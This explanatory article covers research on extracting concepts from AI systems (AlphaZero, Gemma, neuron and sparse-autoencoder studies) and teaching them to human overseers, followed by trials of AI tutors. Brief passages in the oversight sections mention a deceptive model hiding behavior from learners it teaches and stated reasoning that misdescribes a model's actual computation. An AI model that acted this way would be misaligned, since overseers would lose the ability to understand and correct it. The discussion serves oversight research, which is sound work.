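# Teaching people new concepts with AI tutors and interpretability tools

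## What it means for people to learn an AI system's concepts

Teaching people the concepts that an AI system uses has been proposed as a way to help humans check such systems. A system that learns a task from data or practice may come to rely on concepts that no person has, and its overseers can follow its reasoning only as far as they share those concepts. The teaching would use interpretability tools and AI tutors. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activity represents and how that activity produces the model's outputs. An AI tutor is a language model that guides a learner with hints, questions and explanations, whereas a general chatbot would also do the task for them.

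### Concepts, human and machine

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines it in a way that suits teaching, as a unit of knowledge. It counts as knowledge if it helps to solve some task, and as a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. A concept can also be passed on. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use the idea to identify birds, and can teach it to another person or an algorithm, who can then do the same. The definition doesn't require a concept to have a name, so a learner might pick one up from examples alone and never be able to say what it is.

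The chess example comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In one position, most players would continue attacking near the enemy king by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 as part of a plan to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, only this plan keeps the advantage. The concept is whatever makes regrouping right in this position and others like it, rather than the move itself. A player who had learned the concept would find such moves without being prompted.

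A machine concept is a concept that a model uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) define the term more broadly in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, as any property whose value for a given input depends on some function of the machine. Their definition covers both familiar concepts ("the model refuses to answer this") and unfamiliar ones ("neuron 1383 fires"). They admit that the line between machine and human concepts is blurry. For instance, what a model scores as a good answer depends partly on the people who trained the model and wrote the prompt.

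### Concepts as directions

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. A list of a thousand numbers fixes a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space: the further the network's activity lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Such a direction is a concept vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, start from the best-known case, in which adding a "male to female" vector v to a network's representation of "king" lands near its representation of "queen":

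representation(queen) ≈ representation(king) + v

The arithmetic is less dependable than the example suggests. One widely used set of word representations solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

Altering a vector and observing how the output changes gives better evidence. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave the company's model Claude an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet a vector for "spider" became active partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced it with the vector for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the "spider" vector helped produce the original answer.

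The method behind this result searches, for each word in the model's vocabulary, for the activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Anthropic's technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, notes that the basic method finds only concepts that match a single token (a word or a piece of one). These word-linked patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Much of the rest handles things like grammar and fluent phrasing, so it is not necessarily exotic, but the method is poorly suited to finding concepts that have no word.

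Not every concept is a direction. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and researchers found no linear representation at all for some relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive. Many researchers train a second network to extract the directions because they think individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, whereas Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are mostly legible without this step. The two views are closer than they sound because, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is.

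In one study from the survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the state of the board from its internal activity. Their readout was right only 62–75% of the time when it classified pieces as black or white, but 99% of the time when it classified them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The model represented the pieces relative to the player to move, which a human observer would not have tried first. This concept differs only slightly from the human one, and a person can learn it in a sentence. It is unclear whether harder concepts can be taught as easily.

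### What machines know and what people know

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2022 keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, for a language that would let people learn from AI. An accompanying diagram shows two overlapping circles, M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge. The overlap is knowledge that people and machines share, H minus M is knowledge that only people have, and M minus H is knowledge that only the machine has.

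In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim illustrated the gap with the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. Someone from another culture can learn a rough definition in a minute, but understanding the word properly requires learning a good deal about Korean culture. People from different cultures at least all have families and want to survive. People and machines don't share even that much, so Kim expects the gap between them to be wider.

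The standard example of M minus H is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move astonished expert commentators. According to Kim, players can perhaps explain it in hindsight, in pages of detail, but do not know how to generalize it. Even if they can explain this one move, they still lack the concept as defined above.

However, a surprising move is weak evidence that there is a concept behind it. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. If AlphaGo found the move mainly by calculating further than a person can, there may be little to teach. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero to try to show that M minus H, the knowledge that the machine has and people do not, is not empty.

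In the talk, Kim also describes what happens when researchers assume that M equals H. For years they explained image classifiers by scoring each pixel for its importance to the decision. In 2018 Kim and others found that scrambling a trained network's weights made its predictions random but left the pixel explanations looking virtually the same. Kim says researchers chose pixels because people can see them, and also blames the lack of any measurable goal for these explanations. The second cause would apply even if M minus H were empty.

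### Why this matters for oversight

Human-legible oversight means checking an AI system's reasoning and plans in terms that the people responsible understand. What they can check therefore depends on the human vocabulary, the stock of concepts that those people understand and can apply. ("Vocabulary" is slightly misleading, since a concept need not have a word.)

If developers require a model to reason and explain itself only in concepts from this stock, overseers can follow everything, but the model loses whatever ability depended on other concepts. A Go program confined to moves that a commentator could justify in advance would presumably never have played move 37. It is hard to say how much ability models would lose under such a rule in general, and the loss probably varies a lot between tasks.

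Without such a rule, nothing in ordinary training keeps a network within human concepts, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes. When a model uses a concept that has no human word, its text may substitute the nearest human concept, so the stated reasoning no longer matches the computation that produced the answer. An overseer may find this hard to spot, because the text would still be fluent and plausible even though it misdescribed the decisive step. Kim also expects the unwelcome surprises to involve concepts that people lack, since those concepts are likely to underlie behavior that people failed to anticipate.

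This dilemma assumes that the human vocabulary is fixed. If it can grow, developers can let the model keep its concepts and teach the important ones to the overseers. But a vocabulary that gains one concept a year would be useless for overseeing a system that gains thousands. The view that teaching can make oversight work therefore rests on the empirical claim that people can learn the concepts that matter for safety at least as fast as new models add them. Kim and colleagues themselves warn that, without major breakthroughs in interpretability, rapid progress in language models may outpace human understanding.

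Kim does not think that people can learn everything. When an audience member raised this after the talk, Kim answered that M will never equal H, that there is no time to learn all of M, and that some of it may be impossible for humans to understand. If so, the field has to choose which concepts to learn, and Kim suggested starting with a concrete problem such as hallucination, in which a model makes things up. The same audience member asked why researchers should not restrict M instead of expanding H. Kim's reply addressed the size of M but did not answer that question, which matters because restricting M is the main alternative.

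### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes the fullest argument for extending the vocabulary. It treats understanding and controlling AI as a problem of communication between people and AI systems, which divide up the world differently, and proposes coining new words, as people do in that situation. A new word might stand for a human concept that the model should follow or a machine concept that people should learn.

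Words are an attractive way to convey an AI system's concepts, partly because those that survive in a language are usually precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. Their level of detail falls between a full account of a network's computations, which nobody could hold in mind, and a record of its inputs and outputs. Words also save people from spelling out an idea every time and can be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new label also guards against assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. For example, researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet mapped.

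Hewitt and colleagues disagree with people who expect larger models to converge on human concepts without any special effort. They argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were approaching human performance, but should widen as machines pass it. This prediction is open to the doubt about raw computing power raised above. To those who would prefer a complete map of a network's internal parts, they reply that biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand the worm in any meaningful sense.

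A stronger objection is that existing words are enough. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description in ordinary language might capture any concept, but argue that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. Their case is therefore about efficiency, and the "can't" in their title is stronger than their argument supports. Efficiency still matters a great deal if overseers are short of time.

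To show that the idea is workable, they add a new word to a language model and train only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, until prompts containing the word produce the preferred responses. One such word made Google's model Gemma meet length requirements that it had never met when asked in plain English. Another made its answers more varied. Without the new word, when repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target in 100 guesses. The new word raised that chance sharply.

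Both of these words convey a human concept to the model. Only one experiment started from the model's own concept, by training a word on the answers that Gemma itself scored highest. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers produced by requests for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, compared with 3.2 for requests for "extremely not" good ones. The second kind of request could lead to a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe, which is consistent with Gemma often scoring its own refusals lowest. This finding reveals only a little about the model, and the experiment did not test whether users could learn what the word meant.

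In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model to explain its new words in English. They then replaced each word in the prompt with its explanation to test whether the effect was the same. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery or short answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behavior and the target, and the English explanations closed 83%. Existing vocabulary therefore works nearly as well for concepts that people already have, roughly as the objectors would expect.

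In the same study, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. Both models respond to "lack" as a request for brevity and no English speaker would, so a person and a model can evidently use the same word for different concepts.

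### From proposal to practice

The first step in carrying out the proposal is to find a concept inside a model and establish that people do not already have it under another name. Someone then has to teach it, perhaps with an AI tutor, to people whose firm habits of thought may conflict with it. Learners may feel that they have learned the concept when they have not. To test them, Kim and colleagues suggest showing them new cases, asking them to predict whether the concept applies, and comparing their answers with the model's.

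The teaching also needs a safeguard, because the teacher may be the same system that the learners are supposed to check. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a model in conversation depends on the model's cooperation, and that a deceptive model could hide important behavior. Oversight also depends on learning speed, which is how much a person learns per hour of study, as measured by a test taken without AI help. Even a large gain in learning speed helps oversight only if the number of concepts that overseers need does not grow even faster.

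## Finding concepts that a model uses and people lack

Finding a familiar concept inside a network is fairly easy. A researcher who wants to know how a chess program represents bishops can compare the network's activity on positions with and without them. People can't collect examples of a concept they lack, so researchers looking for unfamiliar concepts need another way to tell which cases belong together. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's decisions to do this.

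### The line AlphaZero chose and the lines it rejected

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move (its policy) and an estimate of who will win (its value). The search uses both to explore a tree of moves and replies. It ends with one preferred line of play and many others that it examined and dropped.

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains why the program prefers one line to another. The preferred line may contain more of the concept, as when a plan makes the player's pieces more active, or less of it, as when a plan avoids losing a piece. Sometimes two lines are about equally good and the program picks one arbitrarily. The search then gives both lines similar values and visits them about equally often, so the researchers can identify these cases and leave them out.

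They also kept only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. Two players this strong should rarely disagree because of ideas that every player learns early, such as not giving away the queen.

### Solving for the vector

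The next step is to run both lines through the network and record the activity of one layer at each step t. Call this activity z⁺ for the chosen line and z⁻ for a rejected one. In the layer that Schut and colleagues relied on most, each z is a list of 16,384 numbers. The concept vector v has the same length, and the product v·z (multiply the matching numbers, then add up the results) measures how strongly the concept is present. They look for the v that solves this problem:

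minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

The constraint requires the chosen line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step. For a concept that the plan avoids, the inequality reverses. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. The method minimizes it so that the concept contains nothing irrelevant, since doing so tends to set most of those numbers to exactly zero.

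As written, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. A working version has to rule this out, for example by requiring v·z⁺ to exceed v·z⁻ by some fixed amount. Suppose the required gap is 1, the layer holds only three numbers, and z⁺ − z⁻ is (2, 0, 1) at the first step and (2, −1, 0) at the second. The smallest vector that works is then (0.5, 0, 0), because 0.5 × 2 = 1 at both steps. This vector uses only the first number to separate the chosen line from the rejected one.

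The vector v has 16,384 numbers, so many vectors would satisfy just a few constraints, and most of them would be meaningless. Schut and colleagues therefore also find alternatives that branch off at each step along the chosen line, and they require v to separate the chosen line from all of them. Fewer vectors satisfy these added constraints, so the one they find is less likely to reflect noise or blend several ideas.

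Before looking for unknown concepts, the researchers tested the optimization on known ones, using labeled positions. They fitted vectors on 80% of the examples and checked how often the inequality held on the remaining 20%, where guessing would be right about half the time. It held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and only 76% for concepts computed by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Simple concepts needed few examples. For the presence of pieces, ten examples often worked nearly as well as the full set.

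A network can also represent something without using it. To check for this, the researchers shifted AlphaZero's activity slightly along the vector for a strategic theme and gave the program puzzles on that theme. It solved more of them, and the vectors that had done best on the held-out positions helped most. This is good evidence that the method can recover concepts that affect play, at least when the concepts have names. Unnamed concepts have no labels to check against, so the researchers relied on two filters instead.

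### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors the optimization finds represent something players already know or fit only a single position. The first filter tests teachability, meaning how much a learner who lacks the concept improves on new cases after seeing examples. The learner is a weaker copy of AlphaZero, saved during its training. Schut and colleagues chose the latest saved copy that picked the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, so that the learner was as strong as possible while still lacking the concept.

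They then collected positions that illustrate the concept, which they call prototypes, and set some aside for testing. The student trained on the rest by adjusting its move probabilities toward those of its teacher, the finished program. This training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student's score was the share of unseen prototypes on which it chose the same move as the teacher. Since any lessons from a stronger player might help, the researchers also trained a comparison student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less on the concept. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student could reach a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play.

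This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter removed a further 27.1% of those that remained, by asking whether AlphaZero's games explain a concept better than human games do. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity. From each set they computed basis vectors, a small stock of directions from which one can rebuild most of the activity in that set by adding them in the right proportions. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector v from each stock in turn:

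novelty(v) = (error when rebuilding v from human games) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if the score was positive however many basis vectors they used.

If we started with a hypothetical 10,000 candidate vectors, the teachability filter would leave 240, and the novelty filter would cut these to about 175, or less than 2% of the original set. The teachability filter would remove almost all of the rejected candidates.

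Some independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. In the layer that produced most of the concepts, the network's activity varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for human positions. The raw positions varied along nearly the same number of directions (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans), so the difference arises from how the network processes them.

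Still, the novelty filter is only a rough test of whether people lack a concept, because it measures what they have played, as represented in AlphaZero's network, rather than what they know. A player may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it. The filter may also be biased. The vectors come from lines that AlphaZero calculated, so they might be slightly easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, even when the idea is familiar to people. A concept passes with any positive score, however small, and nearly three quarters of the teachable concepts passed. It seems safest to treat these as candidates that human experts still have to judge.

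The teachability filter may keep concepts that people can't learn, because the student is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same architecture and much of the same experience. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a network may differ from teaching people. The filter could also discard a concept that a strong player with a good book would have understood.

### What the surviving concepts look like

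In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can immediately chase it away with a pawn move to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, a square it could have gone to in the first place. But the pawn move leaves Black's king slightly exposed, so in one of the main lines White can later sacrifice the queen, which would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

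Schut and colleagues point out that provoking a pawn move in this way is not new. They think the novelty may lie in the sacrifice, which brings no immediate win and only lets White go on developing pieces. When they compared the concept's vector with vectors for labeled concepts, they found strong links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links show roughly where the concept lies among familiar ones, but nobody could play the position from them.

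So the concept looks more like a new combination of old ideas than an entirely new idea. Schut and colleagues count both as superhuman knowledge, which makes it easier to show that machines have knowledge people lack. New combinations are also easier to teach, since learners can build on ideas they already have. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), describes the trial in which four grandmasters studied such positions as preliminary.

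### Asking a model to describe a new word

AlphaZero's search supplies a rejected alternative for every choice. An ordinary language model has no such search tree, so Hewitt and colleagues used the new words described in the previous section. A word trained on a set of examples comes to stand for whatever common features the model detects in them, and the researchers can then ask the model to describe what the word means.

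The model's description of a new word might be wrong, so the plug-in test checks it by putting the description in the prompt in place of the word. This test proved useful when Gemma gave "lack" as an odd synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that the researchers first took the synonym for a failure, because they had expected something like "short" or "concise". Then they asked for a tiramisu recipe as "a lack answer", and Gemma replied with clipped fragments, such as "Mascarpone" and "Coffee", each written as its own sentence. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce this terse tone. The new word had picked up a feature of the examples that the researchers' own label left out.

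However, the plug-in test only checks whether a model's description works on the model itself. The description "lack" passes, but it would mean nothing to a human reader. To be useful for teaching, a description must also work on people. Testing that would require giving people the description and asking them to sort new cases.

Longer descriptions are easier to read but can drift from the concept. After the researchers trained a word on incorrect answers, one of Gemma's descriptions mentioned a complete failure to understand the prompt, and another mentioned truncated sentences and random characters. Both convey that the answers are bad, but neither says that they are false, and a confident, fluent, false answer would not fit either description well. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody knows when such self-descriptions can be trusted, and suggests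 that they may be less likely to appear when the concept is not closely tied to particular words.

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model can report only on the small part of its activity that is linked to words. If an unfamiliar concept lies outside that part, asking the model about it may produce a plausible answer that has little to do with the concept.

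The method also depends on having the right examples. To find an unknown concept, researchers would need examples that share something nobody has identified, perhaps answers that a model strongly prefers for no reason its developers can see.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a decision to explain or a set of examples to imitate. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of many directions, of which only a few are in use at any moment. If z is the activity, d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the amounts in which they are present, training minimizes something like this:

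‖z − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first part penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction is a candidate concept vector, usually called a feature. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. They have found features this way for famous people, countries and technical properties of computer code.

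Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Anyone with a concept in mind can label examples and train a detector for it, or just ask the model for what they want. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. People can't use these methods for a concept that nobody has thought of. In a typical search, researchers run a sparse autoencoder over a large collection of texts, pick out the features that predict some outcome, such as which headlines people click on, and have a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis that people can test on new texts.

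Labeling features makes it harder to find concepts that people lack. Labels have to use existing words, so an unfamiliar concept will either get the name of the closest familiar concept or seem incoherent. Researchers who then rank features by how easy they are to interpret will put the unfamiliar ones at the bottom.

A high interpretability score doesn't guarantee that a feature reflects something the model learned. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can produce features that score about as well on common measures as features from trained networks. Some of the structure evidently comes from the text itself. Before teaching a feature to anyone, a researcher would want to change it and confirm that the model's behavior changes as expected.

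Scientific models offer a better check, because people can compare a candidate concept with the world. In early 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Other scientists can measure fragment lengths without the model and test whether they separate patients from healthy people. The concept was also unusually easy to teach, because biologists already knew what fragment length was and only had to learn that it carries information about this disease.

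### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they seem to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. In 2023, raters scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median score was zero.

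In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view, argued that it was based on misread evidence. He looked at each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata says that the exact numbers depend on what counts as one job. He attributes the earlier results partly to design flaws in old networks and partly to weak tools. When he retrained the old image classifier with newer design features, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

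Cammarata thinks the neurons that look mixed became that way during training, by adding cases that resemble the ones they already covered. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself". Each addition is related to the case before it, even though "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

Two more studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is fairly easy to rule out, and near-misses would be harder. In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.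 They also found that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", which explains a pairing that otherwise looks arbitrary.

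Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the new view stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, in which Chris Potts of Stanford calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure is partly compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know what each part responds to without knowing how a few hundred thousand parts together produce an answer.

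A model is much harder to oversee when its computation has many parts. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their model while raising its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, and the largest about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, no overseer could read all the descriptions for a single token.

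For finding concepts that people lack, the cat-and-car neuron may be more interesting than the 90%. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. For years people saw one visual category as two unrelated ones because they sorted the images by their own concepts. A neuron that represents an unfamiliar concept would probably look much the same at first. So some of the neurons that researchers still cannot explain may be good places to search, though others are presumably just messy.

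### How extraction fails

All of these methods look for directions or single units, so they can miss concepts like the circle of weekdays in the previous section. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that a network can build a representation from parts that are not themselves features. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such concepts. Their results show that some useful concepts are directions, but don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge the method can find.

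A vector can also mix ideas. Schut and colleagues noticed that vectors for particular pieces worked slightly less well in the part of the network that estimates who is winning. They suggest that this part may represent bishops and knights together as "light pieces" rather than separately. If so, a "bishop" vector extracted there is partly about knights. Tests on labeled examples reveal such errors for known concepts, but with an unknown concept, a student might spend weeks learning a blend of two ideas that the model keeps apart, or fail to learn it and conclude that the concept was too hard.

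Descriptions can fail even when the unit is real. The automatic description of the "John" neuron lists the kinds of text that activate it but does not mention John. It would help someone predict when the neuron fires but mislead them about what it does, so a learner who studied it would acquire a different concept from the model's.

### Choosing concepts that matter to an overseer

Orgad and colleagues offer a possible standard for choosing which concepts to teach. They argue for judging interpretability by whether it enables decisions that people would not otherwise have made, and they count the chess concepts as a success. Applied to oversight, this standard would favor concepts that would change what an overseer approves or blocks.

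Neither of the filters applied to AlphaZero's concepts measures whether a concept affects decisions. This hardly matters in chess, because Schut and colleagues start from the program's choice of moves, so every concept they find bears on a decision. Features from a sparse autoencoder have no such link, and most of them would make no difference to an overseer. One could apply the chess approach to language models by having a model propose several plans, picking out cases where its preferred plan differs from the one its overseers would have chosen, and looking for the vector that separates the two. Nobody has shown that this works at scale, and a language model's rejected plans may be less informative than the lines in a chess search.

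Interpretability teams have become more selective. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to decompose whole models toward work with more immediate uses in safety, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey writes that such investigations often require knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

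Neurons can already help with some of this work. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also found that the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. But people already have the concept of harmful text, so these results provide little evidence about unfamiliar concepts. Most extraction methods also require access to a model's weights, as Orgad and colleagues point out, so outside overseers depend on the company that built the model.

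An overseer might also want to recheck some of the concepts that the teachability filter discards. Many of them are probably noise. But if changing a concept's vector reliably changes the model's decisions, and no student can learn the concept from examples, the overseer should at least know that it exists. Since teaching would not help, the developer might have to stop the model from relying on it.

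## What randomized trials show about AI tutors and learning speed

Someone who has found a promising concept still has to teach it, and the people who oversee AI systems have limited time to learn. AI tutors might help them learn more in that time. So far, researchers have tested these tutors mostly on ordinary subjects such as mathematics, physics and programming.

In November, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence about AI in education, up from 20 in March. The March edition (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tools improved students' work while students had access to them, but that results were mixed once students worked alone. An overseer may have to apply a concept without a tutor, so the most informative trials end with an unaided test.

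### What an AI tutor does

A tutor has to work out why a learner went wrong, give enough help for the learner to continue, and choose what to practice next. Software did all of this long before language models. According to *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026), the older systems relied mainly on hand-written rules and scripted replies, so they struggled with questions their designers had not foreseen. A language model can respond to whatever the student writes.

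A pupil who answers that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has probably added the numerators and the denominators separately. A tutor that recognizes this can ask whether 2/5 is larger or smaller than 1/2, and the pupil may notice that the sum is smaller than one of the fractions being added. AI tutors often get help identifying such mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on the mathematics platform Eedi. When a pupil chose a wrong answer, the platform sent the model the question, the answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The researchers had told the model to ask questions that would lead pupils to find their own mistakes.

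Tutors also need to limit how much they tell students at once. PS2 Pal, a physics tutor built on ChatGPT by the Harvard lecturer Gregory Kestin and colleagues, revealed only one step at a time and encouraged students to try a problem before seeing the answer. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that its developers also limited it to a few sentences per message, because ChatGPT tends to be long-winded. They gave it the correct solutions in advance so that it would not make them up.

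*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate method for choosing the next problem. The program can't measure a student's understanding of a topic directly, so it keeps many guesses at once. Each guess consists of three numbers: the student's performance at the start, the performance the student could reach after solving every problem, and the gain from each problem. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the student's chat with the tutor was. Asking what a line of code does counts as productive, but demanding the answer doesn't. The program gives more weight to the guesses that fit this evidence. It then simulates many sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, picks the one that should lead to the greatest mastery, and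 gives the student only the first problem in it. After the student solves that problem, the program plans again.

### How to read an effect size

Trials use different tests, so researchers usually report the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the scores are spread:

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

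If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The two groups' scores still overlap a great deal, so a randomly chosen student from the tutored group would outscore one from the other group only about 58% of the time.

The figure of 0.28 SD comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), whose results also show how much an effect size depends on the test. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a five-question test straight after studying, and 3.9 points higher on a ten-question test a week later. The advantage fell by almost half in percentage points but by only a quarter in standard deviations, from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores on the longer test were less spread out.

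### Bloom's two sigma and later yardsticks

In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations above students taught in an ordinary class, a gain that would move an average student to the 98th percentile. He called the search for an affordable way to match this gain the "2 sigma problem", after the Greek letter that stands for a standard deviation. Developers still use the figure as a target. For instance, *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* cites it in support of AI tutors for pharmacy students.

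Later research does not support an effect of that size. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2024 review by Nickow and colleagues that put the average gain from structured human tutoring at 0.29 SD, about a seventh of Bloom's figure. Part of the difference is probably because Bloom's tutored students also took regular tests and did corrective work until they met a high standard, which students in the ordinary classes did not do. His experiments were also short, and their tests covered only the material just taught.

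Most attempts to improve education have effects much smaller than 0.29 SD. A 2020 analysis by Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomized trials. Earlier practice software has typically raised scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.20 SD, though this range is a rougher estimate than the other benchmarks, and the best systems did better. Burns cites a review of 50 studies that found intelligent tutoring systems could match human tutors. According to The Hechinger Report, their main weakness was that many students didn't want to use them.

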